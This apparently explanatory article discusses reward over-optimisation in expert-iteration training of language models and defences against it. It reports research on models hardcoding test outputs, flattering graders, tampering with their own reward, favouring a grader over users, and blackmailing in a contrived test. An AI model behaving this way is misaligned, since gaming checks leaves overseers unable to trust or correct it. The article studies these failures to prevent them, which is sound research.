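|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1% | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.61 | −1.21 |

The score improves with each row of the table, but true quality peaks near τ = 1.5 and then drops sharply, so choosing by score alone would select the setting with the worst true quality.

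### Why more rounds make it worse

Exactly fitted rounds compound, so a temperature that is safe for one round may not be safe for three. In the table, τ = 1.5 is the best setting for a single round, but three rounds at that temperature lead to the result in the bottom row.

Small samples offer some protection at first. A group of 16 answers contains none of the exploits 85% of the time, so even always keeping the top-scoring answer produces a training set with only 15% exploits. But a model that fits this set starts the next round with exploits in 15% of its answers, and 92% of its groups then contain at least one. By the third round, almost every selected answer is an exploit.

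The problem is worse if the scorer changes along with the model. In a toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had the small model Qwen3.5-2B rate its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria and used the ratings as rewards. All 60 runs started from the same model but ended with different behaviors. In some runs the model claimed to have feelings, in others it produced strings of hyphenated words, and in others it praised its own answer as worth 10 out of 10. Zhong used GRPO rather than resampling, but resampling has no way to correct such a loop either.

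### What a correct-or-wrong checker prevents

When the reward can only be 0 or 1, an exploit can't score higher than a genuinely correct answer, so the runaway shown in the table above can't happen.

The trouble comes from questions on which honest attempts usually fail. In programming, a model can hardcode the expected results of known tests instead of solving the problem. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists this among the things current AI systems routinely do to score well. Suppose a model hardcodes in 5% of its attempts and those attempts always pass, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Hardcoded programs then make up 21% of the passing ones. If training makes hardcoding more common without improving honest attempts, that share rises to 57% after the next round and 87% after the one after that. It grows more slowly if honest attempts also improve.

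Occasional mistakes by the checker are also concentrated on hard questions. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, 5% of the accepted answers are wrong at a pass rate of 50%, 31% at a pass rate of 10%, and 83% at a pass rate of 1%. A low τ gives hard questions extra influence, which is useful when the checker is reliable, but here it gives more weight to the data with the most errors.

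### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023, using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and smaller ones, trained on its verdicts, as the scorers. As Wang and colleagues recount in their paper on Wasserstein robust training, the scorer's reward kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the stand-in's reward peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues described the true reward with the curve

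gain = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the scorer. The gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and back to zero at twice that distance.

Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so for n = 16 its square root, d, is 1.35. Three exactly fitted rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to taking the best of 4,096 answers, which gives d = 2.71. If one round reached the peak of the curve, three would lose nearly the whole gain. Real fine-tuning moves the model less than this, and nobody has shown that the curve holds for repeated rounds, but the calculation suggests that a good stopping point may be close to a bad one.

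### Does small-scale gaming spread?

The exploits described so far each stayed on one task. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used expert iteration to test whether small forms of gaming lead to more serious ones. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were easy to game, beginning with flattery, then checked whether the models would tamper with their own reward on a task they had not trained on. The models occasionally did. Training them to behave well on the early tasks made tampering less common but didn't eliminate it. The tasks were artificial and the models are now old, so the study shows that gaming can spread this way with expert iteration, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

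In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues ask which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, tries to measure those pressures so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The covariance form does this more simply for a single redraw. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as trying to please the grader. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model, reaches a similar hypothesis.

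Training on varied questions weakens a trick that works on only some of them, but it may strengthen a habit of working out what the checker will accept, because that habit raises the reward on all of them.

The evidence from real models is mixed, and neither of the two studies described here used expert iteration. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader would reward one thing while another authority, such as users, wanted something else. Versions with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

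### Choosing the tilt with a few true rewards

Raising τ is the simplest defence, but the right value depends on how reliable the scorer is. Suppose a scorer marks one of the m options in a multiple-choice question. It marks the correct option with probability a, and when it is wrong, each incorrect option is equally likely to be marked. By Bayes' rule, the mark should multiply an option's odds by a(m − 1)/(1 − a). Setting exp(1/τ) equal to this gives, for four options, τ = 0.30 if the scorer is right 90% of the time, 0.51 at 70% and 1.44 at 40%. At 25% the scorer is no better than chance and τ becomes infinite, so the scores have no influence.

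Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, find the setting by experiment. They choose answers with probability proportional to

π(y|x)^α × exp(βr(x,y))

where β is 1/τ and α sharpens or flattens the model's own preferences. They collect true rewards for 200 questions, then adjust α and β to make the average true reward as high as possible. Training doesn't change the model itself.

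The main test used ScienceQA, a set of science questions with two to five options, and an artificial scorer with adjustable accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. Following the scorer alone matched the scorer's accuracy. The calibrated mixture generally beat both. With a very accurate scorer, α fell close to zero because the model's probabilities added little. When the scorer's accuracy dropped to about 40%, roughly chance, the best β reached zero. Below that level, a negative β worked best because the scorer's choice of an answer was evidence against it.

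This is good evidence that a small set of trusted labels is enough to set τ, and a team could repeat the calibration before each round of expert iteration. But the artificial scorer's mistakes were random. Training can teach a model to exploit a scorer's mistakes, and 200 questions would probably miss an exploit that appears in one in a thousand answers. The "true" reward can also have gaps. In a second experiment, on GSM8K, the program that computed the true reward compared only the final number with the reference, so it would have accepted the crossed-out sixes.

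### Fewer rounds and a shorter distance

Stopping early works if something other than the scorer shows when to stop. People or a stricter checker can grade a small set of answers that is never used for selection, and those grades can show when true quality stops rising. Slowing gains in the score are not a reliable signal, because in the example above the score was still rising when quality collapsed.

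Limits on KL divergence restrain rare exploits better than common flaws, because the model can adopt an already common flaw without moving far. Raising a trait from 1% of answers to 60% requires a divergence of at least 2.1, while raising it from 20% to 65% requires only 0.48. A limit of ln 2 (about 0.69) per round would allow the second change in full but hold the first to about 28%. Restarting from the base weights each round also limits drift, but it does not remove flaws from the data that the latest model writes.

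Wang and colleagues argue that such limits also suppress useful improvement, so they change the objective instead. Their method assumes that the learned scores may be wrong by up to a set amount, and picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best possible policy. This adds a bonus to answers that have a high score but a low probability, which discourages the model from concentrating its probability on one answer. On held-out prompts, the method's true reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Standard robust optimisation, which guards against the lowest possible reward instead of the largest shortfall, reached only 0.79, so too much pessimism did more harm than ignoring errors in the scores. The bonus could be added to the rewards before a softmax, though the experiments covered only policy gradients.

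Better checkers address the cause. For maths, Uesato and colleagues found that rewarding only final answers gave similar accuracy to rewarding each step, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitates such feedback. For programs, tests that the model never sees make it harder to hardcode the expected outputs. Both approaches take more work than checking one number, and a learned model that scores each step has errors of its own.

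### Reading the data before training

Expert iteration has an advantage here over methods that update the model after every small batch. Each round produces a fixed dataset, so people or another model can read the selected answers before anyone trains on them.

Reading the answers catches patterns that are visible and reasonably common, such as hardcoded tests, padded refusals or a phrase that a judge happens to score highly. A random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a pattern that occurs in 1% of the data, but only a 26% chance if the pattern occurs in 0.1%. Errors collect in answers with very large weights and in questions with a single accepted answer, so it makes sense to read those first.

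Comparing the selected answers with the rejected ones is more informative than reading the selected ones alone. If another model labels all 16 answers to each question for traits such as length, flattery and skipped steps, the covariance form gives the expected shift in each trait before training. For example, flattery in 10% of the selected answers looks alarming if the rate was 2% before selection, but not if it was already 10%. This method works only for traits that somebody thought to label.

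Filtering bad examples out of the training data may not remove an unwanted trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits that fine-tuning had given a version of Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Filtering the fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. One possible reason is that filters miss mild versions of a trait. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, provided that the model that wrote the data started from the same weights. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans includes a similar warning about training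 on AI-written data and adds that a trait may stay hidden until something triggers it.

In expert iteration, the model that generates the answers and the model trained on them always share their starting weights, so the condition for subliminal learning holds in every round. The risk is probably smallest in the first round, when the model is trained on its own answers and has few new traits to pass on. It grows as the later models, whose answers are used to retrain the base model, drift further from it.

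Even with a complete description of the data, a team could not be sure what training on it would do. A research group trained models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured how all 24 changed. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, megasilverfist (2026) reports that the best predictions from people's theories had a rank correlation of about 0.30 to 0.36 with the results, depending on how blank predictions were scored. The highest possible score was 0.85. Reading the data therefore can't replace testing the trained model, including on behaviour that seems unrelated to the training task. If a test finds a problem, the team can change the selection rule and run the round again, because it still has the previous model and the scored answers.
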